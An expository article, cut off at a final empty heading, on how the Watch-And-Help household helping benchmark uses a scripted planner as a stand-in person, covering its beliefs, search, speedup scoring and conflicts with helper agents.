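# Scripted planners as stand-ins for people in household helping benchmarks

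## Why household helping benchmarks use a simulated person

A household helper agent is a program that does chores alongside a person, such as fetching plates while someone sets the table or putting away half the shopping. Researchers hope to run these programs on robots in real homes, but much of the work so far uses benchmarks set in simulated homes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring.

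Helping is awkward to benchmark because the test needs someone to help. Testing whether an agent can load a dishwasher requires a dishwasher and some dishes, but testing whether it can help someone load one also requires a person who has a goal, moves about the kitchen and keeps working while the agent gets involved. In most of these benchmarks, a second program acts as a stand-in for that person during training, testing, or both.

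Household helping benchmarks still usually use stand-ins for people. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scores household robots over simulated weeks spent with couples and roommates, whose reactions come partly from a script and partly from a language model. The best documented stand-in is an older and much simpler one from *Watch-And-Help* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2021), in which a planner, a hand-built program that searches for a course of action, plays a character called Alice. Puig, Shu and colleagues described how the planner works in an appendix, released the code, and had real people play Alice in a small share of the tests, so the planner can be compared with people.

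### The Watch-And-Help task

The task takes place in VirtualHome-Social, a simulator of furnished apartments where two characters can act at the same time. The planner usually controls Alice, who represents the person. Bob is the helper agent being tested.

In the Watch stage, Bob gets one full recording of Alice doing a household task alone. Nobody tells Bob her goal. In the Help stage, both characters start in a different apartment, with the objects in new places, and Bob has to help Alice reach the same goal as fast as possible. The episode ends when they reach it, or counts as a failure after 250 steps. In one step, each character does one small thing, such as walking a metre towards the fridge, opening it or picking up an apple. Each character sees only the objects in its own room that are not inside closed containers, a condition known as partial observability, so much of any task is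 searching.

The Watch stage matters because the apartment changes afterwards. The cabinet where Alice found the wine glass is in another home, so Bob has to work out what she wanted rather than replay the recording.

"Wanted" here means only what is specified in a goal, which is a list of goal predicates. Each predicate is a checkable statement about where objects should end up, with a count. The list "ON(plate, dinnertable): 2; ON(wineglass, dinnertable): 1" means any two plates and one wine glass on the dinner table. Puig and colleagues defined 30 kinds of predicate under five activities: setting the table, putting away groceries, preparing a simple meal, washing dishes, and reading a book with a snack. A goal has between two and eight predicates, and the combinations in the test tasks never occur in training.

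This makes scoring easy, since the simulator only has to count plates, but it leaves a lot out. Alice's goal is fully specified before she starts, she never changes her mind, and she has no preference about who carries what. A high score shows that a helper can put objects where someone else wants them, which is a real part of helping people but clearly not all of it.

The main measure of help is speedup, the number of steps Alice needs alone divided by the number needed with Bob, minus one:

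speedup = L_Alice / L_Help − 1

(The paper's formula has L_Bob in the denominator, but its definition in words makes clear that this means the length of the joint episode.) If Alice needs 120 steps alone and 80 with Bob, the speedup is 120/80 − 1 = 0.5. Halving the time gives a speedup of 1. If Bob gets in the way and the task takes 150 steps, the speedup is −0.2. *NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) is a follow-up in which Bob has no recording and must infer the goal while helping. As a guide to what is achievable, it reports an average speedup of 1.29 for a helper that already knew the goal, roughly equivalent to cutting a 100-step task to 44 steps.

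Both lengths in the formula depend on Alice. If she searches badly on her own, L_Alice is large and Bob has more room to shorten the task. Speedup therefore describes the pair of agents, and a different Alice could change Bob's score even if Bob stayed the same.

Two other measures accompany it. Success rate is the share of episodes that reach the goal in time. Cumulative reward combines speed and success by adding 1 point for reaching the goal and subtracting 0.004 for every step. Finishing at step 80 therefore gives 0.68, while running out of time gives −1.

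Three helpers matter for the comparisons with real people:

- The hierarchical planner picks the next predicate to work on by Monte Carlo tree search, which tries out many simulated futures, and then plans backwards from that predicate to an action it can take now. It is nearly the same program as Alice's.
- The hybrid keeps the backward planning but picks predicates with a policy that it learned by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward.
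- The random-goal helper is the hierarchical planner with a randomly chosen goal, which makes it competent and often a nuisance.

In their conference slides, Puig and colleagues illustrate the random-goal helper with an example in which Alice wants one glass and two forks on the table, and Bob wants a glass in the dishwasher. They also tried a helper that learned everything, including the individual actions, but it did no better than one that acted at random.

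### Why a program plays Alice

The most obvious reason is the number of episodes that training requires. The training commands in the code that Puig and colleagues released set 100,000 episodes for each of the hybrid's two training stages. Not all of these need a partner, because the hybrid first learns to do tasks by itself. But if only a tenth of the episodes in one stage needed a partner, and a person took three minutes over each, training one version of one helper would still require 500 hours of a person's time, and researchers rarely train only one version.

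Testing takes fewer episodes than training, but still many. Puig and colleagues ran each of 100 test tasks five times with different random seeds, for a total of 500 episodes per helper. When 12 people played Alice, they completed 90 trials across three helpers, or about 30 per helper.

A simulated person also makes tests easier to repeat. A person playing Alice who has set the table once in an apartment knows where the forks are, so the second helper tested on that task works with a better-informed partner than the first did. Researchers can assign tasks to avoid this, but they then need more people, and they still cannot bring back the same people without what they have learned when somebody proposes a new helper two years later. A program stays the same and starts each run with no memory of earlier ones. The Alice planner makes some of its choices by chance, so two runs of a task can differ,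 but those differences average out over many runs.

In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) also note, for agents that build web apps and documents with a user, that recruiting real users for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat. In *LUDIUS*, Kim and colleagues chose a language model with open weights to play the residents so that they could freeze it and reuse it. A different language model had drafted a set of reactions for each episode beforehand, and human reviewers checked the episodes. In test runs with two leading models, 84% of the residents' responses were reactions already in the benchmark, and lines that the residents' model improvised changed the pass-or-fail result in only 6 of 1,500 episodes.

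Most lists of reasons also include safety. Puig, Undersander and colleagues (2023), in *Habitat 3.0*, a later simulator for robots and virtual people, name safety, scale, cost and the difficulty of standardising a benchmark as the problems with testing on real people. Puig Fernández (2023), in his doctoral thesis, *VirtualHome*, likewise wants to develop assistants safely and at scale before anyone deploys them. The safety argument seems to me to apply only partly here, since it supports simulated homes over robots in real kitchens.

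Safety is a reason to use a simulated home instead of a robot in a real kitchen, but it doesn't justify simulating the person too. A real person can safely take part from a keyboard, and VirtualHome-Social has an interface for this. The reasons to use a simulated person instead are cost and repeatability.

The obvious candidate to play Alice is a program that copies people. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, had built such programs for a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. They recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people for each kitchen layout and trained a model to predict which action a person would take in a given situation. These programs sometimes got stuck repeating an action, such as walking into each other, so the researchers added a rule that freed them with a random move.

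That was in a small kitchen with six possible actions, whereas an agent in VirtualHome-Social has 167 on average, and most of what it needs may be behind a door. Puig and colleagues judged that imitation policies of this kind would not reliably perform complex tasks under partial observability, so they wrote a planner instead. Their judgement is plausible. An imitation policy that makes one odd move can end up in a situation that no recorded person was ever in, where its next move is likely to be worse, and a long search through cupboards offers many chances for this to happen. But they report no trial of an imitation-trained Alice.

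The planner was as reliable as its designers wanted, finishing 95.4% of episodes on its own in a harder test set whose goals mix two activities. But it has no direct link to human behaviour, whereas even a clumsy imitation policy has some human habits because it learned from human games. The planner resembles people only as far as its designers made it, and someone has to check afterwards how close the resemblance is.

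More recent stand-ins use language models. *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives each simulated person a personality, habits and a day of activities from 9 am to 9 pm, and one of its two task types is an open-ended variant of Watch-And-Help. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) reuses that setup with ten simulated people to study when a robot should ask a question before acting. These characters have far more varied goals than Alice does, but researchers use them for the same reasons they used earlier stand-ins.

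### Three jobs for one stand-in

In Watch-And-Help the planner does three separate jobs, and it is easy to run them together because the same program does them all.

The planner produces the demonstrations for the Watch stage, which show it working alone. Puig and colleagues generated another 5,303 demonstrations just to train the model that infers goals. The planner's behaviour in these recordings has to reveal a goal roughly as a person's would, but its response to a helper is irrelevant because no helper is present. On the main test set, 85% of the predicates that the goal model named were correct, and it found 96% of the true ones. Both figures rose to 99% when the model received Alice's actions. This accuracy is presumably due in part to Alice doing nothing except pursue her goal. It would be harder to infer the goal of a person who stopped to wipe the counter or look for her phone.

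The planner is also the training partner, and the hybrid practises beside it after learning to do tasks alone. The hybrid earns 2 points whenever either character satisfies a predicate and loses 0.1 at every step, so it can gain by leaving to Alice whatever this particular Alice does reliably. A good training partner has to put the helper through the situations that real people will create, but it need not be realistic in every detail, as long as what the helper learns carries over to them.

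Finally, the planner serves as the test partner, the Alice Bob works beside when he earns his published score. For this role, scores beside the planner must predict scores beside people, or at least put the helpers in the same order. A fairly crude program might meet that requirement, while a very lifelike one might not if it differed from people in the one respect that separates a good helper from a bad one.

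Researchers who simulate users for search and dialogue systems make much the same distinctions. Balog and Zhai (2023), in *User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems*, stress that the requirements for a simulator depend on whether it is used to train a system, expand a dataset or evaluate a system. Bernard and Balog (2024), in *Towards a Formal Characterization of User Simulation Objectives in Conversational Information Access*, set one measurable aim for training and another for evaluation. A simulated user for training should behave as real users do, while one for evaluation should give the system a success rate close to its rate with real users.

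Bernard and Balog then used five dialogue datasets to compare simulated users with different levels of patience and different attitudes on both aims, behavioural similarity and accurate prediction. The two rankings often disagreed. In one case, an impatient, critical simulated user matched the reference behaviour better than an impatient, positive one on both measures of similarity, yet missed the reference success rate by 0.80, compared with 0.20 for the positive one. Across the datasets, the correlation between behavioural similarity and accurate prediction was negative in six of ten comparisons. The experiment shows that the two aims can favour different simulated users. It is weak evidence of how often this happens in practice, because it is small and its success labels came from a formula that Bernard and Balog chose themselves.

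Zhou and colleagues found a similar split using 351 real working sessions. They compared six simulated users, and the one that behaved most like real users was not the one whose sessions best reproduced a reference ranking of agents. None of the six came first on all the measures.

Watch-And-Help uses the planner to produce demonstrations, as a test partner and as a training partner, so whether it is human-like needs to be assessed separately for each use. People's ratings of how human the planner looks in videos of it working alone are evidence about the demonstrations. Trials in which people replace the planner in the Help stage are evidence about its use as a test partner. These trials are also evidence about its use as a training partner, but mainly through the results for the hybrid, the only one of the three helpers that learned how to help while working alongside the planner.

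## How the planner that plays Alice sees, believes and acts

The planner runs the same short loop at every step of an episode. As Puig and colleagues describe it in their appendix, Alice:

1. observes the objects in her room;
2. updates her belief, which records where each object might be;
3. fills the gaps in her knowledge with a guess, so that she has one complete imagined apartment to plan in;
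4. searches for a good order in which to do the remaining parts of the goal, and picks the first;
5. works backwards from that part of the goal to an action she can take now;
6. takes that action and discards the rest of the plan.

The loop then repeats, carrying over only the belief and the guess. "Belief" and "guess" are shorthand for numbers in a program, but they make it easy to ask what a person would do at the same stage.

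### What Alice sees

The planner works from a scene graph rather than the camera images that VirtualHome-Social can produce. The graph lists objects and the spatial relations between them, such as an apple being inside a fridge. Each object has a number that stays the same throughout the episode, so Alice can tell one plate from another.

Partial observability limits the graph to objects in Alice's current room that aren't inside closed containers. When she enters the kitchen, she immediately knows the position of every fork on the counter. She can't mistake a water glass for a wine glass or overlook a plate behind the toaster, but she also can't see through an open door into the next room. People who play Alice choose from the same set of visible objects, so they have the same advantage and limitation. Comparing them with the planner therefore tests how each plans and searches, but shows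 very little about how people notice things in a real kitchen.

### The belief

At the start of an episode, the planner has a list of the objects in the apartment but not their locations. For each object, it keeps a probability distribution over the places it might be. Until Alice has seen anything, this distribution gives every place the same probability.

In their conference slides, Puig and colleagues illustrate this with a wine glass that may be in a drawer, in the fridge, on a counter or in a cabinet. Suppose Alice has not yet looked at any of the four, so each has a probability of 1/4. She opens the cabinet and finds an apple but no glass. The cabinet's probability drops to zero, and the planner scales up the others so that they add up to 1 again:

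P(drawer | not in cabinet) = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3

If the fridge turns out to have no glass in it either, the drawer and the counter go up to 1/2 each.

| Place | At the start | After the cabinet | After the fridge too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Fridge | 1/4 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Counter | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Cabinet | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The same look inside the cabinet also settles where the apple is, so all of the apple's probability moves there.

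This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and a careful person would agree with every step. Alice's initial beliefs are much less like a person's. She considers a wine glass as likely to be in the fridge as in the cabinet, though hardly anybody would look for one in the fridge.

It is easy to work out roughly what this costs her. With four equally likely places, she finds the glass in the first, second, third or fourth place she tries, each with probability 1/4, so on average she searches

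(1 + 2 + 3 + 4) / 4 = 2.5 places.

Now take a person who gives the cabinet a probability of 0.7 and the other places 0.1 each, and suppose these probabilities are accurate. She starts with the cabinet and searches on average

0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.6 places.

The gap widens in a larger home. With 20 possible places, Alice searches 10.5 on average, while a person who assigns a probability of 0.7 to one place and spreads the remaining 0.3 over the other 19 searches 4. Alice covers one metre per step, so a few extra cupboards can add many steps to an episode.

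The person's advantage over Alice depends on objects being where she expects them. If the simulator put the glass in a random place, she would search 2.5 places on average in any order, so her expectations would neither help nor hurt. If it tended to put glasses in odd places, she would do worse than Alice. Puig and colleagues chart how often each object starts in each location, but Alice begins with a uniform belief whatever those frequencies are, so she can't exploit any sensible pattern in them as a person could.

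Alice's belief has a separate distribution for each object, so when she finds one plate in a cabinet, she learns nothing about where the second plate is unless she can see it too. Most people who found one plate would expect the others to be nearby.

A language model can supply some of this common sense. In *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023) repeatedly asked one where objects such as apples and strawberries might be in a home. They used the answers as the starting belief for an agent in VirtualHome, the simulator that VirtualHome-Social extends. An agent that combined this belief with tree search still performed poorly across 800 generated tasks. Further experiments suggested that the main cause was the number of possible action sequences. The agent did well once the language model also proposed which actions were worth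 trying.

A better belief could still help Alice more than that result suggests. The agent that Zhao and colleagues tested had to search over individual actions, whereas Alice's planner has another way of keeping the search small. A commonsense belief would also change where she goes first, which is when she acts least like a person.

### Planning in an imagined apartment

A belief is hard to plan with because it covers many possible apartments. If the wine glass could be in three places, the fork in five and the plate in four, there are already 60. The planner therefore picks one place for each object at random, using the probabilities in the belief, and plans as if the result were the real apartment.

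The planner keeps its guess about where objects are until Alice sees something that contradicts it. If the guess puts the glass in the fridge, Alice acts as if the glass were there until she sees that it isn't. The planner then draws a new place for the glass and keeps its guesses about other objects that the observation has not contradicted.

If the planner didn't keep its guess about where the glass is, Alice might never reach the fridge. Suppose the fridge is six steps away, at one metre per step, and the planner picked one of four places at random at every step. After first picking the fridge, the chance of picking it again at each of the next five steps is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. Alice would keep turning round in the middle of the room. Keeping the guess makes her look purposeful, as a stand-in for a person should.

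The method resembles Thompson sampling, in which a program draws one hypothesis at random and acts as if it were true. It is fast and works well enough for Alice to finish most tasks. But every object in the imagined apartment has a definite place, so there is nothing left to find out, and this makes Alice's plans worse in two ways.

One result of Alice planning around a single guess is that she ignores convenient alternatives. Suppose two closed cabinets are in a straight line from her, one 2 metres away and the other 10 metres away, and the glass is equally likely to be in either. If each metre takes one step and opening a cabinet takes no time, checking the near one first takes 2 steps if the glass is there and 10 if it isn't, for an average of 6. Checking the far one first takes 10 steps, or 18 with the walk back, for an average of 14. Most people would check the near one on the way past.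 Alice guesses each cabinet half the time, so she averages 10. When she guesses the far one, she walks past the near one without checking it because she assumes the glass isn't there, even though both are equally likely to hold it.

Alice also never goes anywhere just to learn something. A person who needs a plate, a fork and a glass might look in the kitchen first, since one look there rules out many places for all three. If Alice guesses that all three are in the living room, her plan leaves out the kitchen because going there would be a detour. She learns only from what she sees while fetching things, though the belief module uses all of that information.

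Zhao and colleagues also plan with sampled apartments, but they draw a new one from the belief for every simulated future, so an action scores well only if it does well across many possible apartments. Their search also tracks what the agent would see along the way, so a plan can be "open the near cabinet, and go to the far one if the glass isn't there", which would fix the cabinet example. This search is much harder, because the planner has to prepare for many apartments at once.

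### From the goal to a subgoal

Alice now has a goal and a complete, if partly imaginary, apartment. She still has to decide what to do first.

Alice has 167 actions to choose from on average, so there are more than 10²² possible sequences of ten actions. Fetching a single glass may take more than ten steps, which makes searching directly over her actions impractical. Puig and colleagues therefore use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to choose among subgoals, which are single predicates such as a certain plate being on the table, and a second planner to work out the actions.

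The planner forms the set of subgoals by taking the predicates that Alice has not yet achieved and keeping those that she could achieve in the imagined apartment. It also replaces each type of object with a particular one. In the example that Puig and colleagues give, the goal needs two plates on the dinner table. The imagined apartment contains two plates, numbered 12 and 52, and the table is number 31. The set of subgoals is then

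{ON(12, 31), ON(52, 31)}.

The goal itself accepts any two plates, but the second planner needs to know which plate to walk towards.

Eight subgoals can be done in 40,320 different orders, and a bad order may make Alice cross the apartment several times. MCTS looks for a good order without trying them all. It builds a tree in which the first level of branches holds the subgoals she could do first, the next level those she could do second, and so on. Each simulation follows one path down the tree, continues beyond the part already built (a rollout), and adds the result to the running average of every branch it passed through.

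The search has to balance trying the branches that have done well so far against trying those it knows little about. Puig and colleagues don't print the rule that Alice's planner uses for this. Zhao and colleagues print a common one, which at each level picks the option *a* with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average result of the simulations that chose *a*, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and N is the total number of simulations that have reached this point in the tree. π(a) is the weight given to *a* before the search starts. Zhao and colleagues take these weights from a language model, but a planner without one can give every option the same weight. The second term shrinks each time the search tries *a*, so it acts as a bonus for options tried less often, and *c* scales this bonus.

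Suppose the search has tried "plate first" 40 times with an average of 0.6 and "fork first" 5 times with an average of 0.5, and the prior π is 0.5 for both. With *c* = 1, the scores are about 0.68 for the plate and 1.06 for the fork, so the next simulation tries the fork. With *c* = 0.1, they are about 0.61 and 0.56, so the search stays with the plate. A small *c* makes the search settle on an early favourite, which may be the wrong one if its first few results were lucky, while a large *c* makes it spend much of its time on options that already look poor.

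### From a subgoal to an action

The second planner uses regression planning, which works backwards from the desired state. Suppose the subgoal is to get a wine glass into the dishwasher, and in the imagined apartment the glass is in a closed cabinet across the room. To put the glass in the dishwasher, Alice must be holding it. To grab it, she must first open the cabinet, and to do that she must be standing near it. She can already walk towards the cabinet, so the planner stops there and returns that walk as the first action.

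Working backwards is efficient because it considers only actions that contribute to the subgoal, and most of the 167 available actions have nothing to do with wine glasses. *Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (2022) also uses regression planning, with the same cycle of updating beliefs, replanning and taking the first action, to produce expert demonstrations for training other agents. For that purpose, the planner has to finish the task but doesn't have to resemble a person.

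Alice takes the first action in the plan at the same time as Bob acts. The planner then discards the remaining actions and makes a new plan. Planning takes 0.05 seconds per step on average, or 12.5 seconds over an episode of maximum length (250 steps).

Alice's plan rests on a guess that her next observation may contradict, and Bob may have moved something since the plan was made. Replanning at every step handles both cases without a separate mechanism for detecting that something has gone wrong, although most steps of a walk across the living room reveal nothing new.

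### The rule about doors

Puig and colleagues wanted Alice to close containers as people do at home, so they added a rule by hand, separate from both planners. She closes a container when she finds nothing in it that she needs, or when she has taken out or put in everything she meant to.

The planner wouldn't close doors on its own. Closing one takes a step, and no predicate in the paper's goal definitions rewards a closed door, so an efficient plan leaves cupboards open. (An example in the slides does list a closed dishwasher as a goal.) Puig and colleagues found that requiring Alice to close doors made her behave more like a person at home, though they give no measurements.

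People surely do close containers behind them in daily life, but they may not in the benchmark, where those who play Alice are told to finish as fast as possible and so have good reason to leave doors open. The rule that Alice closes containers also affects Bob, the helper. Each container she closes hides its contents from him again, and each closing step adds to the time she takes alone, which makes it slightly easier for him to improve on that time.

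The planner's designers added this rule after noticing that people do something the program didn't. They could make it more human-like by adding other habits the same way, but only habits they thought of.

### Bounded rationality

Puig and colleagues describe Alice as having bounded rationality, the term for acting sensibly but not optimally because computation is limited. They mean that her plans are reasonably efficient but not the best possible, which is a natural result of planning in a twentieth of a second. They name three settings of MCTS that make her more or less optimal:

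- The number of simulations determines how reliable the averages are. With few simulations, one lucky result can decide which subgoal comes first.
- The maximum length of a rollout determines how far ahead she looks. With short rollouts, she may fetch the nearest object first even when this leads to a long walk later.
- The exploration coefficients, like *c* above, determine how evenly the search spreads its effort.

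In *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues likewise treat the number of simulations and the rollout length as the way to adjust how rational the simulated person is. In principle, one could tune Alice to be as efficient as an average person. But the original paper reports no such tuning and gives no values for her settings, so she is better described as a fast planner that turned out somewhat inefficient than as a model fitted to human inefficiency.

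Better settings would also fix only part of the problem. More simulations, longer rollouts and a well-balanced exploration coefficient would generally help Alice order her errands in the imagined apartment, but they would not stop her from imagining the wine glass in the fridge. Her oddest behaviour comes from the uniform belief and the random guess, and when the guess is wrong, even a perfect search can send her to the wrong room. Viewers of recorded episodes remarked that she occasionally searched rooms in a counter-intuitive order. Puig and colleagues attributed this to both her bounded rationality and the random sampling of plans, of which only the first would improve with more computing time.

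Alice's mistakes in ordering subgoals are probably similar to the ones people make. Random variation in the averages can easily hide a small difference between two subgoals but rarely a large one, so a short search mostly picks the wrong subgoal when the choice makes little difference. People rarely think hard about whether to fetch the forks or the plates first when both are in the kitchen, but most would notice if their plan involved crossing the apartment six times.

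Alice's mistakes mostly lack the patterns found in people's mistakes. Someone who keeps her glasses to the left of the sink at home will tend to look there in other kitchens, and someone who forgot the napkins yesterday may forget them again today. People also check the same drawer twice, or put down something they were carrying and lose it. Alice does none of this because her belief keeps every observation. Her odd choices come from random draws, and the draws in one episode don't affect those in the next.

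Bob could learn a person's habits and prepare for them, for example by bringing the napkins she always forgets. But Alice's errors are random, so he can learn only that she generally searches inefficiently and that it helps to reach the objects before she does. A benchmark built on random error therefore doesn't reward help based on knowing someone's habits, which people who live together often give each other.

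### How a helper reaches Alice

Alice's planner does not represent Bob. Its belief and its imagined apartment contain only the locations of objects, and its subgoals specify where objects should end up. Bob can influence Alice only by changing what she sees or what she can do, for instance by moving an apple or standing in her way. The benchmark's helpers plan which object to deal with but not which path to take, and they sometimes block her by accident.

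*Building Cooperative Embodied Agents Modularly with Large Language Models* (2023) uses a planner of the same design as a baseline and describes it as inferring the other agent's intention and adapting its subgoal. That description fits one version of Bob, who drops a subgoal that Alice is about to pursue. Alice's planner, as Puig and colleagues describe it, does not infer Bob's intention or adapt its subgoal to him.

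Bob cannot tell Alice what he knows. The simulator can pass messages between agents, but Puig and colleagues leave direct communication for future work. If Bob knows that the wine is in the cabinet and wants Alice to know it too, he has to open the cabinet while she is in the room, or leave it open until she comes in.

The planner works well when Bob reveals the object Alice needs. In one example from the slides, Alice is looking for wine when Bob opens a cabinet with a bottle inside. The bottle appears in her next observation, so her belief assigns all of its probability to that cabinet. The planner corrects its guess, and she walks over and takes the bottle. If the cabinet had been empty, her belief would still have improved, but her actions would not have changed until her current guess failed and the planner had to draw another location.

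Bob can help in this way without intending to. Puig and colleagues identify this as the main reason a Bob who acts at random can sometimes speed up the task, though on average they found no significant difference between Alice with a random Bob and Alice alone. This kind of help depends a lot on how little Alice knows at the start.

In the wine-glass example, suppose Bob reveals the contents of one of the four places at random before Alice starts looking. With probability 1/4, she sees the glass and has only one place to visit. Otherwise, three equally likely places remain, and she visits 2 on average. Bob's random act reduces the average number of places she visits from 2.5 to 1.75.

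For the person who correctly gives the cabinet a probability of 0.7, the same act reduces the average number of places searched from 1.6 to 1.3. If we counted places searched instead of steps, Bob's speedup would be 0.43 with Alice and 0.23 with the person. These numbers leave out walking, carrying and much else, so we can't use them to estimate how far off real scores are. But they show that a helper who reveals things can look more useful with a stand-in that starts with no idea where anything is than with a well-informed person.

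Bob can also mislead Alice by acting out of her sight. In another example from the slides, the goal is to put two apples and a cupcake in the fridge. Alice has seen an apple in a cabinet, and Bob takes it. She still believes it is there, because her belief changes only when she observes something that contradicts it, so she walks back to the cabinet to get it. Psychologists call this a false belief, and they often test whether children understand that other people can have one by using an object that someone moves while its owner is away.

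Alice's false beliefs are unusually firm. She stays certain that the apple is in the cabinet, even as time passes and although a second character is also collecting apples. When she finds the cabinet empty, strict Bayesian updating gives no basis for choosing where to look next, because every other place already had a probability of zero. The program has to make those places possible again, and the paper doesn't explain how. A person in her position would probably have suspected Bob before setting out, and might have checked the fridge first.

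Such a trip can noticeably lower Bob's score. Suppose again that Alice needs 120 steps alone and would need 80 with Bob, a speedup of 0.5. If she walks six metres to the cabinet and six metres back for nothing, and this adds 12 steps to the episode, the speedup falls to 120/92 − 1, or about 0.30. Bob helped by taking the apple, but he loses part of the credit because Alice couldn't infer that he had taken it. He would have done better to take an apple she hadn't seen, or to take this one in front of her.

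In the online version of the task, used in *NOPA*, Puig and colleagues let both characters see the whole apartment, although the same planner controls Alice. She has nothing to search for, so Bob can neither show her where the wine is nor leave her with an outdated idea of where the apples are. A helper in the original version can therefore gain by finding things for Alice, while a helper in the online version can gain only by working out what she wants and carrying it.

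## Reacting to a helper and adapting to one

When Bob carries a plate to the dinner table, Alice's planner crosses that plate off her list. A person in her place might also conclude that Bob is doing the plates, and start on the forks. The planner is only reacting, which means it replans because the world has changed, with no model of who changed it or why. Adapting, as the person does, means changing a plan because of what one has concluded about the partner's goals, abilities or likely next actions. Puig and colleagues use the words in much the same way, describing Alice as reacting to changes that Bob causes and Bob as having to adapt to Alice's plan.

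*Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* uses a looser definition, in which co-adaptation occurs when both parties change their "behavior and/or mental models" in response to changes in the task or the team. Alice would arguably qualify, since her behaviour changes whenever Bob moves something she needs. The narrower definition is more useful for judging a stand-in because it describes something that people do and the planner can't.

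Suppose Alice watches Bob carry a wine glass from the table to the dishwasher. In a second episode, a bug in the simulator moves the glass there while Bob stands still. If Alice ends up with the same beliefs about the objects in both episodes, her planner chooses her next action in the same way. A person in Alice's place would probably fetch the glass after the bug, but would wonder what Bob was trying to do after seeing him take it.

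The same difference shows up in the mathematics. Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, model a person working with a robot as someone who picks an action *a* with probability

P(a | x, h),

where x is the current state of the world and h is the history of what the person and the robot have done. In the same notation, Alice's planner picks an action with probability

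P(a | b, s, g),

where b is her belief about the objects, s is the imagined apartment and g is her goal. If Bob has taken the same glass away five times, h contains that fact and b does not.

### Dividing work, waiting and handing over

Dividing work means leaving something undone because somebody else will do it. Alice's planner can't do this on purpose, because in its model of the apartment objects move only when Alice moves them. A plate that she leaves in the cupboard stays there in that model.

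One version of Bob, a hierarchical planner that is given Alice's true goal, removes the subgoal she is about to pursue from its own set. For example, plates 12 and 52 both belong on table 31. If Alice is heading for plate 12, Bob's set shrinks from {ON(12, 31), ON(52, 31)} to {ON(52, 31)}, and he fetches plate 52. Alice keeps both plates in her set, so if her next search happens to select plate 52, she turns towards the plate Bob is already fetching, and he has to change his plan again.

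This Bob did better than every other helper except the "oracles", which can see the whole apartment. Puig and colleagues say this is both because he knows the goal and because he avoids Alice's next move. It is hard to say how much each contributed, because they describe the avoidance only for the version of Bob that knows the goal. Some of his advantage may come from doing all the coordinating, which a real person would share.

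People also wait for each other. Huang, Cakmak and Mutlu, in *Adaptive Coordination Strategies for Human-Robot Handovers*, recorded eight pairs of people unloading a dish rack, one passing plates and cups and the other putting them on a shelf. In some trials the receiver also had to match patterns on the dishes to places on the shelf. The giver then slowed down, and stopped 79 times over 96 of these trials. In 35 of those cases the giver was already holding the dish, ready to pass it over.

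Alice would never wait with a plate until Bob was ready for it, because waiting uses a step and only helps if someone else is about to act. She also has no reason to hand Bob anything, since none of her goal predicates puts an object in his hands.

Whether this matters depends on what one measures. Huang and colleagues built the two human habits, slowing down and waiting, into a robot arm and compared it with a "proactive" version and a "reactive" one. With busy receivers, the proactive robot gave the best team performance, so it would have scored highest on a benchmark that counts only steps, but it also gave the worst user experience. The robot with the human habits got more done than the reactive one and kept its better user experience.

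### The wine glass

The clearest case of Alice failing to adapt comes from the trials with the random-goal helper, the competent planner that has the wrong goal. Alice wants a wine glass on the dinner table, and Bob thinks she wants it in the dishwasher. Given how the two planners work, the episode goes roughly like this:

1. Alice puts the glass on the table. The predicate ON(wineglass, dinnertable) is now true, so it drops out of her subgoals.
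2. Bob finds a glass that is not in the dishwasher, takes it off the table and puts it in.
3. Alice sees that the glass has gone. The predicate is false again, so it returns to her subgoals, and her search picks it as the next thing to do.
4. She takes the glass out of the dishwasher and puts it back on the table, and Bob comes to get it.

This goes on until time runs out. Each of Alice's plans is reasonable on its own, because her planner assumes the glass will stay where she puts it. She is also likely to be close to the glass when Bob moves it, so going after it again is a short errand. Because the planner's assumption never changes, it rates the tenth trip as highly as the first.

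A real player in the same situation put everything else on the table first, then went back for the glass and completed the task in time. Puig and colleagues explain that players recognised that Bob might have conflicting subgoals and stopped competing with him over them. They give the same explanation for why the random-goal helper succeeded more often with people than with the planner.

The player's solution works partly because the simulator ends the episode as soon as all the predicates are true at once, so the glass has to stay on the table for only a moment. The player worked around Bob's mistake without correcting it, so in a real kitchen Bob would have put the glass in the dishwasher a minute later, and the person would have sat down to dinner without it.

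Alice could break the loop without working out what Bob wants, by following a rule such as "if something you have already placed moves away, leave it until last." Puig and colleagues could have added this rule by hand, as they did with the rule about closing doors. But it would reliably handle only one contested object. If Bob also wanted the forks in the dishwasher, he could remove the glass while Alice was fetching a fork, and she would need some idea of what he was going to do next.

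Bob is also partly at fault because he never revises his goal. Each time Alice takes the glass back out of the dishwasher, Bob gets good evidence that he has misunderstood her, and Puig and colleagues point out that a better helper would use it. Oddly, the adaptable player gives Bob less of this evidence by leaving the glass alone for most of the episode.

Conflicts of this kind were common with the random-goal helper. They appeared in 40% of all episodes, and in 65% for two task types, which the paper labels Put Groceries and Set Meal. The goal definitions suggest why food causes more trouble than dishes. All seven foods and drinks that can belong in the fridge can also belong on the dinner table, and five of them can belong on the coffee table. Plates, forks and glasses have only two possible destinations, the dinner table and the dishwasher. A randomly chosen goal is therefore more likely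 to send an apple to the wrong place than a fork. (Reading with a snack uses the same foods, but it also requires Alice to hold a book and sit on the sofa, which no other activity contests.)

A conflict doesn't have to become an endless loop. If the contested object is the last thing on Alice's list, putting it in place ends the episode, and she succeeds by luck, without the planning the player used.

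### How readily people give way

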